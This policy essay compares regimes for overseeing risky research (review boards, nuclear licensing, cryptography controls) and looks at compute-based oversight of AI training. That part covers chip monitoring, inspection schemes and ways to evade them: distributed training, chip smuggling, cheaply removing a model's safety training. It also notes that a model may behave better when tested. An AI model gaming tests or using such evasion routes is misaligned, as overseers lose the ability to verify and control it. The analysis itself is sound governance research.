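Independent boards belong to neither the institution doing the research nor its sponsor, and many are run for profit. They make up only about 2 per cent of American IRBs, but GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that their share of reviews in an FDA database of drug studies rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021. The pandemic may have inflated the later figure by disrupting research at universities and hospitals. WCG and Advarra, two companies owned by private equity firms, accounted for about 92 per cent of the independent boards' reviews in 2021 and roughly 44 per cent of all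 reviews in the database that year.

Critics worry that boards paid by their clients will compete by being lenient, because companies can choose their board and, if it refuses, try a less strict one. The rules generally allow this, and the GAO's test supports the claim that boards differ in strictness.

It is much less clear how often companies shop for approval. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring companies to tell a review board about any earlier board's decision, but it dropped the idea in 2006 because it had found little evidence that such shopping was a serious problem.

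Speed is another reason for companies to choose independent boards. Two of these boards told the GAO that they took about three weeks to approve a study, while two in-house boards took about 18 weeks. A faster board is not necessarily less careful, since independent boards often meet weekly and pay their members, while many university boards rely on volunteers with other jobs. One expert also said private equity had provided well-trained staff. But most of the experts the GAO interviewed worried that pursuing profit or speed might lead boards to give less attention to harm.

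A drug company that finds a lenient board still has to satisfy the FDA, which can stop the trial or refuse its data. A lenient board is more dangerous in private research outside the FDA's authority, where it may be the only reviewer.

The FDA can also inspect the boards, but it has given little attention to the ones that review the most research. According to GAO, a 2024 FDA assessment found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research the agency regulated but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it selected for inspection. The FDA now plans to inspect each busy independent board at least every five years. This should be practical because a few inspections of the largest firms can cover a large share of drug trials.

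### Dependence on the host

An in-house committee has a different conflict of interest. The institution benefits from the grants and products the research brings in. Many members also do similar research, and may be lenient with colleagues because they expect leniency in return. According to RAPS's *Animal Research Oversight in Need of Reform*, a critic named Hansen calculated that 82 per cent of animal committee members and 93 per cent of chairs had a vested interest in continuing animal research.

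Outside members are supposed to counter this bias, but the institution chooses them too. Third World Network (2020), a campaign group, argues that universities fill these places on biosafety committees with compliant people, such as retired bioscience professors. Rules against voting with a conflict of interest do not always work either. In a 2015 survey that GAO cites, a quarter of the academic IRB members who reported conflicts had voted on studies in which they had one.

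Defenders of in-house review reply that an institution also suffers if its committee is weak. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that institutions could not risk complacency because it could lead to trouble in too many ways, and that weak programmes were rare in her experience. While Adelman was seeking tenure, which required senior colleagues' approval, he had to tell senior professors that their work was not good enough. He concluded that a committee could be effective with a committed chair and strong university support.

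An institution's self-interest probably prevents some harms better than others. A university can expect bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit if a worker catches a disease in its laboratory. It has much less to fear from approving an experiment that causes animals needless pain, because few outsiders will hear of it.

### Missing minutes

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group opposed to biological weapons, asked biosafety committees across the country for their meeting minutes. NIH requires committees to provide these on request. Undark puts the number of committees at 390, while The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* gives 439. The Guardian also reports that the Sunshine Project rated fewer than 5 per cent as adequately open to the public. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, a centre of research on potential biological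 weapons, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

NIH officials and committee members replied that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines, according to GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005). NIH tried to clarify the guidelines, and one of its memos, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004), covered how to prepare minutes and give the public access to them.

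The problem persisted in 2021, when Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes. None supplied them within six weeks, though four eventually did and a fifth had them ready after almost five months.

A committee that hides its minutes may still review experiments carefully, so these results are better evidence of secrecy than of danger. Surveys of the committees are more worrying. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions admitted that they had no formal process for making sure the relevant experiments reached their committee. NIH could have discovered this through audits, but it does not audit biosafety committees. An NIH official told Undark that auditing was not the agency's role as a funder.

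### Attention to paperwork

Committees may also focus on keeping records that will satisfy an inspector and neglect the dangers of the research. When the FDA took formal action against IRBs between 2010 and 2021, the most common faults were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. The white paper *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026) argues that biosafety decisions are "shaped as much by defensibility and interpretation as by actual risk".

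An inspector who arrives a year later needs records to tell what a committee considered, but inspectors can look at more than records. OHRP's teams examine 30 to 50 studies at an institution and watch one or two committee meetings, while an FDA inspector reviews at most three studies and does not normally attend a meeting. OHRP's method shows more clearly how a committee makes decisions, but it requires eight to ten people.

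Accreditation could provide more checks without more federal staff. AAHRPP, a private body, accredits about 200 American organisations. It reviews their policies and interviews their staff but does not audit board meetings or decisions. Federal officials told GAO there was no evidence that accreditation improves the quality of review.

### What refusals can't measure

Committees refuse very few proposals, but a low refusal rate could come from a strict committee or a careless one. Coast had rejected only one of 356 proposals in five years, according to figures presented at a congressional hearing. Critics often take low rates as a sign that committees approve proposals without real scrutiny. However, researchers who expect a strict review will improve their proposals before submitting them, and committees usually ask for changes before considering a refusal.

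Counting injuries is not a much better way to judge a board, because an injury may be nobody's fault and a trial may go well because of the researchers. It can also be difficult to agree afterwards whether a board made a mistake. In 2013 OHRP concluded that the University of Alabama at Birmingham's IRB had approved inadequate consent forms for a study of oxygen levels in premature babies. It found that the forms left out foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death at lower oxygen levels. OHRP then put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on what counts as a foreseeable risk, which it had still not finished ten years later.

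A more direct test would be to send committees mock proposals with deliberate faults and count how many they find. GAO suggested this in 2023, along with audits by experts from other committees and surveys of research subjects. HHS has since discussed with experts how to measure effectiveness, but GAO reports that HHS has not adopted any method. Mock proposals would show which committees overlook obvious dangers, but they would not show how many people a good committee protects.

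### Suspending a whole institution's research

Committees seem to do better when a regulator can stop all the research that needs their approval. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The IRB had approved the study without learning of old published reports that linked the drug to lung damage.

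OHRP found that the university's boards did not discuss most new studies individually at their meetings. On 19 July it suspended the university's assurance, which halted more than 2,000 studies, nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. Patients could continue treatment if stopping would harm them. OHRP let research resume within days, on condition that the university reform its review system and re-examine its studies.

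NIH used a milder version of this approach at Virginia Tech. Soon after Adelman joined the biosafety committee in 2007, NIH decided the committee was not working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. Adelman said researchers had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping" and took time to adapt to closer oversight.

A suspension gives managers a strong reason to support their committee, because one bad review can stop the work of hundreds of researchers. The two cases show that a regulator can force a university to change how it reviews research, but not how many accidents the changes prevented. A suspension also punishes researchers who have done nothing wrong, which may make officials reluctant to impose one.

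OHRP does seem to have become reluctant to impose restrictions. It completed 88 inspections between 2010 and 2021 and found fault with the IRB in 42 per cent of them, but it did not restrict any boards or institutions. The FDA restricted eight boards over the same period. In December 2025 HHS reported that staff cuts at OHRP would slow plans to improve inspections.

The threat is even weaker for private companies. If a company takes no federal money, OHRP has no assurance to suspend. The FDA can stop an independent board from approving new drug studies, but it would probably hesitate to do this to WCG or Advarra because doing so would disrupt so many trials.

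Boston has dealt with this gap by adding a committee that the laboratory does not appoint. The city's public health commission convenes the committee, which must approve all research in Boston's high-containment laboratories, whoever pays for the work. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the local rules can delay research and do not necessarily make anyone safer. Her university bears those delays, so she is not a neutral judge, but she also knows how much the city's committee adds to the university's own review.

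## What made these rules enforceable?

Regulators enforced these rules most reliably where researchers needed something the state could withhold, such as reactor fuel or permission to sell a drug. Such a thing is a chokepoint if researchers cannot do without it, few parties supply it, and a regulator can both see who has it and withhold it.

### Six possible chokepoints

Some research is easier to regulate because it depends on a material that regulators can control. Dow's reactor cannot run without enriched uranium, which only a few plants in the world produce. Inspectors can account for it, and the NRC can refuse a licence to hold it. Pathogens are harder to control because they multiply and many of them also live in the wild.

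Premises for research are a chokepoint only when the work needs something unusual, such as a high-containment laboratory. Almost any landlord can supply an ordinary building, as the Reedley case showed, but a regulator that knows the address can still send inspectors.

Regulators can also vet individuals. The FBI checks everyone with access to select agents, the NRC licenses reactor operators, and the FDA can disqualify a doctor from running trials. But a company can usually replace someone who fails a check, so vetting controls who does the research more than whether it happens.

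Most universities depend on public money, so a government can enforce research rules by threatening to withhold it. This doesn't work on a company with private investors, but controlling access to the market works better. A drug maker, for example, needs FDA approval to sell a drug in the United States. However, a company that experiments on its users' moods to improve an app doesn't have to submit anything for approval.

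Secret knowledge is the weakest of the six. A government can withhold its own data, but not what others work out for themselves. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* notes that Restricted Data would include an undergraduate's independent discovery, yet no official would know unless the student told someone. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* observes that knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons spread quickly, but only nine countries have them. One reason is that a bomb also requires material and large plants. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the government could supply the infrastructure for atomic weapons during the Second World War, and it also demanded secrecy.

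Chokepoints are partly the result of political decisions. RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* argues that governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology, and that they adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The FDA's power over drug companies comes even more clearly from law, since companies could sell unapproved drugs if Congress let them. But a legislature cannot create every kind of chokepoint; for example, it cannot make an idea hard to copy.

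### The regimes compared

All the regimes in this table are American except the EU's rules on contained use.

| Regime | Trigger | What the regulator sees | Power to stop work | Main sanction | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing | Building a reactor or holding its fuel | Design, accident analysis, site and records | Yes, before and after it starts | Loss of the licence | Some test reactors need only the Department of Energy's approval |
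| Restricted Data | Subject of the research | Mostly what companies disclose | Can block disclosure, but not discovery | Prison | Independent discovery, especially abroad |
| Select agents | Holding a listed agent | People, rooms, stocks and declared work | Yes | Loss of registration | Unlisted microbes and hidden laboratories |
| NIH Guidelines | NIH money for recombinant DNA research | Committee members and reports of problems | Only through approvals and funding | Loss of grants | Companies without grants |
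| EU contained use | Work with genetically modified microbes | Notifications, risk assessments and premises | Yes | Set by each country | Exempt techniques and laboratories that don't notify |
| Common Rule | Federal money for the study | Written assurances, and records if it inspects | Can suspend federally funded studies | Loss of funding | Privately funded studies |
| FDA trial rules | Testing a medical product on people | Trial plans, earlier results and site records | Yes | Refusal of the data | People who test in secret and never seek approval |
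| Animal Welfare Act | Experimenting on covered animals | Animals, premises and records | Can order violations to stop, but cannot veto a study's design | Fines, now in legal doubt | Rats and mice bred for research |

### Finding, judging and stopping

To enforce rules on research, a regulator has to find the laboratory, judge its work and stop the work if necessary. A regulator can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another.

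Most of these regulators are bad at finding laboratories that hide, because they learn about research when laboratories apply, register or notify them. The FDA has an advantage, since a company that wants to sell a drug must eventually show where its evidence came from. But a town official found the Reedley laboratory, and journalists exposed the herpes vaccine trial in St Kitts.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats finding secret projects separately from monitoring declared ones, because the two need different tools. For declared organisations, the paper suggests full-time auditors like the inspectors the NRC has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. For secret projects, it suggests sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has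 paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The research regimes have little comparable, although the False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers from institutions that lied to get federal money.

A legal right to inspect does not help much if nobody uses it. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, but that none has ever done so.

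Regulators need either expertise or a simple rule to judge research. The NRC and Britain's HSE employ specialists who can assess a reactor or a modified virus, while the select agent programme avoids most judgements by using a list. The Common Rule and the NIH Guidelines leave most decisions to committees. Judging is hardest when a rule depends on where the research will lead. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research only if it would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence or undermine checks on compliance. Officials would have to predict an experiment's results to know whether the treaty covered it.

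Several regulators, including the FDA and OHRP, are good at stopping work they know about. But NIH cannot stop work at a company without a grant, and animal welfare inspectors cannot interrupt an experiment.

A chokepoint helps a regulator find laboratories, because researchers must come forward to get what they need. It also helps the regulator stop laboratories, because it can withhold what they need. However, a chokepoint doesn't improve the regulator's judgement. The NRC can deny a company fuel, but it still has to work out whether the company's new reactor is safe.

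### The attempt to control cryptography

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is a useful test case because the US government tried to restrict private research but controlled little of what the researchers needed. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had little competition in the field. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for people to communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key.

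In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a planned symposium might violate arms export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead. Hellman, a Stanford professor, presented his students' papers himself because the university could defend a professor in court more easily than a student. The government took no action.

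Inman then sought a law similar to the Atomic Energy Act. An internal NSA history, quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), describes his bill as "dead on arrival" in Congress. The agency settled for inviting authors to submit papers for review before publication. Authors did not have to take part or accept the agency's advice. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, declared the scheme a failure, but the scheme lasted about ten years. Inman recalled that it collapsed because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

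The government had more power over people who wanted something from it. An inventor who applies for a patent must describe the invention to the Patent Office, which must order it kept secret if a defence agency asks. The House Committee on Government Operations counted 6,149 of these secrecy orders in force at the end of 1958, and found that no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. In 1978 an order covered an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. He could have gone to prison for two years for describing it to anyone except federal agents. Officials lifted the order that June after protests. An inventor who didn't need a patent could avoid the system by publishing.

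The NSA had another opportunity to intervene when it reviewed grant proposals for the National Science Foundation. It approved one from Ronald Rivest, who used the money to help develop RSA, a system that later protected most encrypted internet traffic. According to the NSA's history, the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". Even reviewers who were experts in the field could not tell from a proposal what the research would produce.

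The NSA did better with technical standards. Companies were reluctant to build products that did not follow the federal encryption standard, which IBM had designed. The NSA wanted IBM to shorten the standard's key from 64 bits to 48, which would have made the code easier to break, and the two compromised on 56.

Export controls also restrained companies, because software makers wanted foreign customers. Vermeer concludes that the controls very probably limited the spread of strong encryption, though determined users still obtained it. There is some evidence that American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. The controls led designers to include weak "export-grade" options in technical standards, which caused security problems for decades.

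According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the export rules could restrict even a talk at an open scientific meeting in the United States, because foreigners might hear it. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that requiring a licence to export encryption source code violated the First Amendment. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) expressed doubt that the ruling would last. The government removed most of the controls in 2000, before the courts had settled the question.

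This history mostly fits the chokepoint explanation. The government influenced products through standards and export licences, but it could not stop the research. The centrifuge companies gave up their research in 1967 after a request with a doubtful legal basis, while the cryptographers ignored a similarly doubtful warning ten years later. The companies depended on the Atomic Energy Commission, whereas the cryptographers did not need the NSA's money. But the cryptographers also had newspapers on their side and a university willing to defend them, so dependence on the government was not the only difference.

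### Other explanations for compliance

Vermeer puts more weight on consensus. In his account, the controls on cryptography worked while researchers and officials agreed they were legitimate, and failed when that agreement broke down. He also credits shared norms in a small community for the success of the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA. This explains the moratorium well, since nobody had the power to enforce it. But people agree more easily to a rule that puts little burden on them. The moratorium was temporary, and the NSA's reviewers rarely objected to a paper. The consensus on cryptography faded as companies found they could make money from encryption.

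Fear of lawsuits or angry neighbours can also make a company careful, and it probably explains much of the biotechnology industry's voluntary compliance in the early 1980s. But General Electric shut its Vallecitos reactor because the NRC ordered it to, and nobody at Pirbright paid for new drains despite the risk of causing a very expensive outbreak. Local opposition had a more lasting effect in Cambridge, where it led to an ordinance that the city could enforce.

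Having few firms to watch surely helped these regulators, but it does not seem to fully explain their success. Few companies run research reactors or hold select agents, but the FDA oversees far more drug trials and can stop any of them. The NSA could not control cryptography research, even though Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year.

The hazards may also have been smaller than people feared. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits careful controls for the safety record of recombinant DNA research, but the record would have been the same if the research was harmless. This weakens the claim that the rules prevented harm more than the claim that companies obeyed them, since a company can follow a useless rule. But low hazards can also make rules easier to obey, if the regulator relaxes them.

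### What the evidence can settle

The Pirbright case shows that liability is an incomplete explanation, and the cryptography case shows the same for small numbers. But the cases cannot show how much of the compliance came from chokepoints, because no government has required licences from a random half of its laboratories and compared them with the rest. Counts of fines and suspensions record what regulators did but leave out laboratories that evade the rules successfully.

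*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) compared US federal agencies more systematically. It scored them on how many restrictions their regulations contain, how many of their staff have doctorates, how heavily they fine powerful companies, and how often their rules mention assessing risk and uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency ranked first overall, followed by the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks. Neither mainly regulates research, so this method is better for finding agencies with useful skills than for finding rules that apply inside a laboratory.

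Success in enforcement is hard to measure. The enforcement score counts large fines on companies now in the S&P 500, an index of big American firms. The FDA ranked in the 90th percentile and the NRC in the 48th. But the NRC can close a reactor without fining anyone, and the score also omits the FDA's clinical holds and its refusals to accept data. A low score could mean that a regulator is weak or that companies obey it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues offered the scores as a way to choose cases for closer study and warned against treating them as definitive rankings.

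Evasion is the biggest unknown. Scher estimates that making frontier AI research a crime would reduce effort on it to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The older regimes provide no measured rate of evasion to check it against. Regulators could measure part of the problem with undercover purchases, for example by trying to buy a select agent without a registration and counting how many suppliers agree to sell.

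## Does AI training depend on anything a regulator could control?

Training the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and governments could control who gets them. Developers cannot do without these chips, few companies make them, and a regulator could count them and block their sale, so they come close to meeting the tests for a chokepoint. Buildings, cloud services, staff, public money and markets offer less control. Chips are still a less durable chokepoint than enriched uranium, because better algorithms keep reducing the number needed to train a model of a given ability.

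### Chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating computing power. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms are easy to copy and skill is hard to measure. Chips are physical objects, and while one company is using a chip, others can't. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. By comparison, the civil goods that nuclear exporters control because of their military uses each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

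The closest precedent for controlling AI chips is the licensing of nuclear material, in which inspectors count a scarce substance and track it from owner to owner. But AI chips emit no radiation, so smuggled ones are harder to detect at a border. They are also harmless in themselves, and manufacturers have sold millions of them. The same chip can train a chatbot or simulate the climate, so examining it tells an inspector very little about its purpose, less than measuring how far uranium has been enriched.

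Theft also matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a thief with a bomb design still needs fissile material, while a group that steals a model's weights can run a copy on far less hardware than training required. Hatz records another objection to the nuclear comparison, that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

The US government already restricts exports of advanced chips. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Jim Banks and five colleagues introduced in April, would require a licence to export powerful data-centre chips to China, Russia and several other countries. It defines the chips by technical measures such as processing performance, so an exporter can check them against a list, as a laboratory does with select agents. But export licences do not constrain an American company that trains a model at home. To regulate domestic training through chips,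 the government would need a rule on possessing or using them.

### Data centres and electricity

A large AI data centre can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need many permits. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity of around 100 megawatts or more in 2023. A regulator could inspect these sites as the select agent programme inspects laboratories. Hiding one would be much harder than hiding the Reedley laboratory, although an owner might put it underground or inside another industrial site.

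It is hard to tell from outside whether a data centre is training AI. Most large data centres mainly do other work, and although a training run draws a lot of power for weeks, so do climate simulations and financial modelling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 possible control methods, found no published study of how often power monitoring would misidentify other work as training. An electricity company could stop a run by cutting off the supply, but that would also stop everyone else's work in the building.

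### Cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, and they record how many hours each customer uses for billing. A government could make these companies check customers' identities and report large jobs. The select agent programme similarly controls suppliers, who may send cultures only to registered laboratories.

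President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reports on very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari considers the order evidence that such reporting is feasible, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a customer tried to cheat.

Cloud reporting also misses developers that own their chips, and Google is both a cloud provider and a developer. A customer can split a job among several providers so that none of them sees the whole job. Providers also earn money from the customers they must report, so they have much the same conflict of interest as a commercial review board paid by a drug company.

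### Staff, public money and markets

A government could vet AI researchers as it vets reactor operators and people who work with select agents. This might keep out some spies but would rarely stop the research. Sastry and colleagues also point out that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far the state can control people's work. Researchers may have more influence when they act on their own initiative. Protests by Google employees, for example, led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a military contract. Staff are also well placed to report a secret training run, if the law protects whistleblowers.

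The largest AI developers rely on private capital, so a funding condition like NIH's would mainly bind universities and small companies that use government-supplied computing. Federal contracts give the government some influence over large developers, but a company can turn down a contract if it finds the conditions too burdensome.

The FDA's power comes mainly from controlling access to the market. That control would be weaker in AI, because a company can profit from a model without selling it, for instance by using it to write software or do research. Most developers still need paying customers, so requiring approval before release would give them a reason to document their training. But that requirement would not have covered the prototype in the Hugging Face incident.

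### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a training run of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 operations a second (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). Chips spend some time waiting for data, so assume that each completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so the company needs about 32,000 chips to finish in that time.

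If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the run needs about 45 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues put the 2023 cloud price of an H100 at about $5.60 an hour, so renting the chips would cost about $390 million. Few companies could afford such a run, and it would be hard to hide.

However, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 5 to 14 months. The table shows how much computation the same result would require three years later, both at a threefold yearly improvement and at the faster end of the range.

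| | Training compute | Chips for 90 days | Power | Rent at the 2023 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | $390 million |
| After three years, improving threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 | 1.7 MW | $14 million |
| After three years, halving every five months | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 220 | 0.3 MW | $2.6 million |

These figures assume the same chips throughout. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

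A rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would soon miss the kind of model it was written to cover. If training efficiency tripled every year, after three years a company could train an equally capable model with one twenty-seventh of that computation. Legislators could lower the threshold to match, but they would then have to supervise anyone with about a thousand chips, and they would have to lower it again the next year.

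Meanwhile, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in three years. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and some experts want to raise the EU's threshold for this reason.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the danger. If the main worry is new abilities in the most advanced models, the threshold can rise as those models advance, because their developers will probably still need huge numbers of chips. If the worry is a particular ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, controlling chips only delays its spread. Sastry and colleagues accept this and suggest using the delay to prepare defences.

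They also recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, and mention the select agent programme, which reviews its list every two years, as a possible model. But that programme took almost five years to remove *Brucella* from its list. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would become about 200 times as efficient in that time.

### Proposals for monitoring compute

Sastry and colleagues discussed several ways for governments to learn who is training large models. Cloud providers and developers could report large runs, and chip makers and sellers could record each transfer in an international registry. Monitoring software could distinguish training from other work without revealing a company's data. They warned that a regulator holding all this information would be an attractive target for spies, and that control over computing could give a government too much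 power.

Shavit proposed a more detailed system of inspection. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and test whether the recorded training runs could have produced the fingerprints. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that a company could not hide some of them from the sample.

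Inspectors could check just a sample of chips, because one fingerprint from a forbidden run would expose it. Suppose the world had ten million H100s and inspectors wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. By Shavit's formula, they would have to check about 7,600 chips a year to catch a run of 10^26 FLOP, but about 206,000 to catch one of 3.7 × 10^24. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumes, catching the larger run would take eight inspectors and catching the smaller one would take more than 200. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021, so even 200 or so seems manageable.

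The technology is a bigger obstacle. Many older chips lack the security features that Shavit's system needs. H100s already contain counters that record their operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari thinks they would do little to stop an owner from cheating. He cites an estimate that tamper-resistant metering on chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

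Other researchers have tried monitoring chips from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to measure the electric current a chip drew while idle, training a model or running a finished one. He fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, idling and running a finished model, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, even when he tried five ways of disguising it. But an inspector would have to supervise the initial recording, because if the operator secretly trained a model during it, the monitor might treat training as normal. The test used only 23.4 hours of data, so it is too early to say how well the method would work across a data centre.

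*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents another classifier, intended to resist evasion and protect the privacy of law-abiding companies. These methods could show that a data centre is training a model, but not whether the model is dangerous.

Regulators would also need to know where the chips are. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a method in which a trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. If many chips stopped replying, the authorities would know that something was wrong.

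*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared data centres by combining inspections with satellite images and records from suppliers of specialised equipment. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further and would use tamper-proof cameras, on-site inspectors and chips that officials could disable remotely. Hardware would have to stay switched off wherever officials could not rule out forbidden work.

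### Ways around the controls

A developer can train a model on chips spread across several sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 1.5. New methods can reduce the communication needed between sites by a factor of up to 500. Start-ups have used them to train models with about 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, using chips on different continents. In one of these runs, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognise.

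Spreading a training run across many sites makes it harder to find by looking for large buildings, but does not reduce the computation it needs. A registry could still count 32,000 chips at 20 sites. However, regulators would probably want to exempt small clusters, partly to spare universities, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers could combine such clusters for a large run. Once better algorithms had reduced the run to 1,200 chips, a developer could divide it among 20 sites with 60 chips each.

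Some dangerous work needs very little compute. In 2023 researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which doesn't add to its training compute. Specialised models can be powerful with little training compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations to train, a total that about 32 of the example's chips could perform in 90 days.

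Companies can also train models abroad. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues reported that buyers were already evading US export controls by smuggling chips, renting them through the cloud or using chips the rules did not cover. Tighter controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. If it succeeded, the United States and its allies would lose much of their control over who gets advanced chips.

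### Could drug-style approval work for AI?

Even with a perfect count of chips, a regulator would not know which models are dangerous. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether a regulator could judge this as the FDA judges drugs, by requiring a company to run tests and using the results to decide whether it may continue.

They argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that AI does not yet meet. A drug is a clearly defined molecule, and the FDA usually knows which companies are testing it. Researchers also know many of the ways a drug can hurt people. They can look for liver damage, for example, and estimate how often it occurs by studying many patients.

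An AI model is harder to define, because a developer or customer can change what it does with further training or new software tools. It is unclear whether the altered model needs a new approval. Nobody has a complete list of the harms it might cause, or enough past cases to calculate their probability. Testers may look only for dangers they have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in normal use.

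A regulator would also have trouble checking what a developer had done, because developers have reasons to keep information about their models secret. Even drug companies do not always complete the tests they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

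One reply is that the most important AI developers are few and easy to find. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that compute providers may notice very large training runs, and that only a few companies may be able to afford them as costs rise. A regulator could then place inspectors at each company. This reply works well for frontier models, but less well for older abilities that a company can reproduce with 1,200 chips.

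The reply also doesn't explain how an inspector inside the company would know which test result should stop a run. Carpenter and Ezell say the lack of well-established measures of catastrophic risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle to drug-style approval. A licence that covered only containment and security would avoid part of this problem, because officials can check whether a sandbox is isolated without predicting everything the model might learn to do.

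Carpenter and Ezell do not think the obstacles are permanent. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers over medicines already on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, while scientists developed better ways to test drugs. AI regulators could learn in a similar way from lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, although a catastrophe might happen before they had learned enough.

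National rules might also push training to countries with weaker ones. Carpenter and Ezell think international coordination matters more for AI than for drugs, because the harm from a model could spread widely across borders. But they note that strict rules can spread too, as when Europe, which long had looser drug regulation than the United States, moved towards the American standard.

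## Which laws and bills already reach AI before release?

Laws in the European Union and California already require large AI developers to notify officials about some models, or to assess their risks, before release. Neither lets an official stop a training run. Two bills in the US Congress would allow this, one of them only in emergencies.

### Notice of large training runs

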